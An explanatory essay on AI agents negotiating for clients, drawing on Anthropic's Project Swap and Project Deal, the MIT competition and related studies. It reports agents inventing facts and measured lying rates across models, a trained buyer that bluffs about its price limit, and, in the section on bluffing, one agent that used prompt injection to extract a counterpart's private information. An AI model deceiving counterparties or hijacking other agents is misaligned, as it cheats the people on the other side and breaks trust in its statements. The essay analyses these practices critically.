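Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how much agents know about their clients. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. A Swedish news article, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), reports that there were 201 participants.

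Each person also ranked ten books. Anthropic compared these rankings with the agents' guesses and found that the agents put 61% of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But the agents' errors severely limit what bargaining can achieve, because an agent choosing between two of the books would pick the one its client preferred only about three times in five, however well it negotiated.

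Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. For most clients, a longer interview may therefore help more than a cleverer bargaining strategy. An agent could also check with its client before committing to a deal, but frequent questions defeat the purpose of delegating.

Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. Colliander reports that half the agents had orders to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much.

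### How hard should an agent push?

By October 2026, Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome, according to a Financial Times report cited by Colliander. The report relied on people familiar with the company's plans, and Anthropic declined to comment. One idea was for users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, the company was working on norms for how models should negotiate with one another.

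The argument for pushing hard is that an agent works for its client. A person who hires an agent to sell a car expects it to get a good price, and the buyer can hire an agent too. If the seller's agent softens its demands out of concern for the buyer, it gives away the seller's money. American stockbrokers, similarly, must seek the best price available for their customers. Loyal Agent Evals, a framework for testing agents against legal standards, uses fiduciary duty as its baseline, so the agent must put its client's interests first.

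Project Swap shows how a cooperative agent can fall short of that standard. 凤凰网 reports that some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their clients had ranked lower, so that everyone would get a book. The researchers chose this generosity when they wrote the instructions, and the clients ended up with books they wanted less, though many people would approve of the same behavior among colleagues.

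A client may also want the agent to be kind. One Project Deal participant asked for a gentle approach because he would be trading with co-workers and didn't want to seem like a haggler. A loyal agent for him would accept a somewhat worse price than it could get. Loyalty therefore requires an agent to find out what its client cares about besides money.

Critics of hard bargaining can point to its effect on everyone else, and to how much of the advantage disappears once the other side also has a tough agent. In Anthropic's markets, clients gave up very little through restraint, since ruthless instructions gained 0.02 in one market and had no clear effect in the other. In the MIT competition, ruthless agents often failed to reach a deal.

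Restraint can be expensive. All the agents in Anthropic's markets were Claude models bargaining on behalf of colleagues, and the tough ones had different instructions but no special training. Training can change an agent much more. After training, Liu and colleagues' Qwen buyer took about four times as much of the surplus as before, mostly at the seller's expense. A client in a one-off sale who chose not to use such an agent would give up a lot of money.

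One alternative is to replace rival agents with a single agent that serves everybody. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave simulated users shared tasks, such as placing a group food order or dividing a budget. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served them all. But these users had to coordinate more than compete. A buyer and a seller who share an agent have to trust it with both their limits, and neither can expect it to take their side. For similar reasons, lawyers generally can't represent both sides of a dispute.

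### Bluffing and lying for a client

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side in a negotiation. But according to a comment on the rule, estimates of value and statements about what a client would settle for ordinarily don't count, by convention, as statements of material fact.

This convention would probably excuse the trained buyer's false claim that it could go no higher than $30, but not an invented rival offer. Some of the agents in Project Deal also made up facts. While arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, one agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. This did no harm, but an agent that made up details about the condition of a used car could cost the buyer a lot.

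False statements are common even among models not trained to haggle. In Zhu and colleagues' business cases, the rate of lying was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in the single digits or low double digits for xAI's models. These differences matter to a client who would be embarrassed or legally liable if the other side discovered a lie.

Albert Carr made the best-known defence of bluffing in 1968, when he argued that business resembles poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for concealing a strong hand. The comparison works when both sides know the rules and have chosen to play. It fits two companies negotiating a supply contract better than it fits a tenant who believes a landlord's agent when it says the rent can't go lower.

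Bluffing can also damage an agent's credibility more than a person's. A single model may speak for millions of clients, so the people and programs it bargains with can learn how often its final offers are really final. If they stop believing it, a buyer it represents who can't pay more than $80 will have no way to prove that, and may lose a deal at $80 that would have suited the seller.

An agent can protect its client's limit without lying about it. It can make an offer, decline to say whether it could go higher and let the other side decide. We don't know how much this would cost the client. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer that learned to bluff and to open low during the same training, and they didn't test the two separately. Developers who say that honesty is too expensive can't know this until someone does.

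Some agents go further and attack the other side's software. Colliander reports that in one of the MIT negotiations, an agent used prompt injection to try to make its counterpart reveal private information. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will follow them. This tactic is closer to theft than to bluffing, because it tries to turn the other agent against its own client. An agent therefore needs to be somewhat suspicious of its counterparts, even if it never intends to deceive them.

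### Strong agents, weak agents and no agent

Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the MIT competition, thinks the technology could either reduce or increase inequality, according to Colliander. Powerful models could give skilled representation to people who could never afford a lawyer or broker. But if the best agents go mainly to those with the most money, differences in bargaining power could grow.

If a cheap agent bargains about as well as a trained MBA student, most people would do better with it than alone. They could still lose to a company with a stronger agent, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it bought from o3. The losses in Project Deal were only a few dollars an item, but a similar percentage of a salary or a year's rent would be a lot of money.

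Better information can narrow the gap between people with stronger and weaker models. A buyer who knows what similar cars sell for can reject a bad price even if the seller has the better negotiator. A client can also set a firm limit in the software that submits offers, so the agent can't exceed it whatever the other side argues. Neither measure ensures an equal split, but both make the worst deals less likely.

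Colliander reports another approach from Anthropic's researchers, who think agents may need a certificate like those brokers and financial advisers earn by exam, and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Such testing would identify incompetent or careless agents, but it would do little about the gap between two competent ones, since both Opus and Haiku might pass.

The law also offers some protection to people who deal with an agent without having one of their own. Loyal Agent Evals treats part of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, as a minimum protection that contracts can't remove. The provision lets people undo certain mistakes they make while dealing with an electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake. It covers a mistyped order, for example, but not a bad price that someone knowingly accepted.

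Businesses may also refuse to deal with their customers' agents. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, points out that a car dealer controls which prices it discloses, how it communicates and what conditions it attaches to an offer. If the dealer withholds that information from shopping agents, even an excellent agent may not help the buyer. Kern raises these concerns with the head of CarEdge, a company that sells automated negotiation to car buyers and would profit from a right to use such agents. Dealers have reason to refuse, since an agent can request quotes from hundreds of them with almost no effort, and most of those requests will never lead to a sale. A rule could require dealers to give agents the same prices they give people while letting them limit the number of requests.
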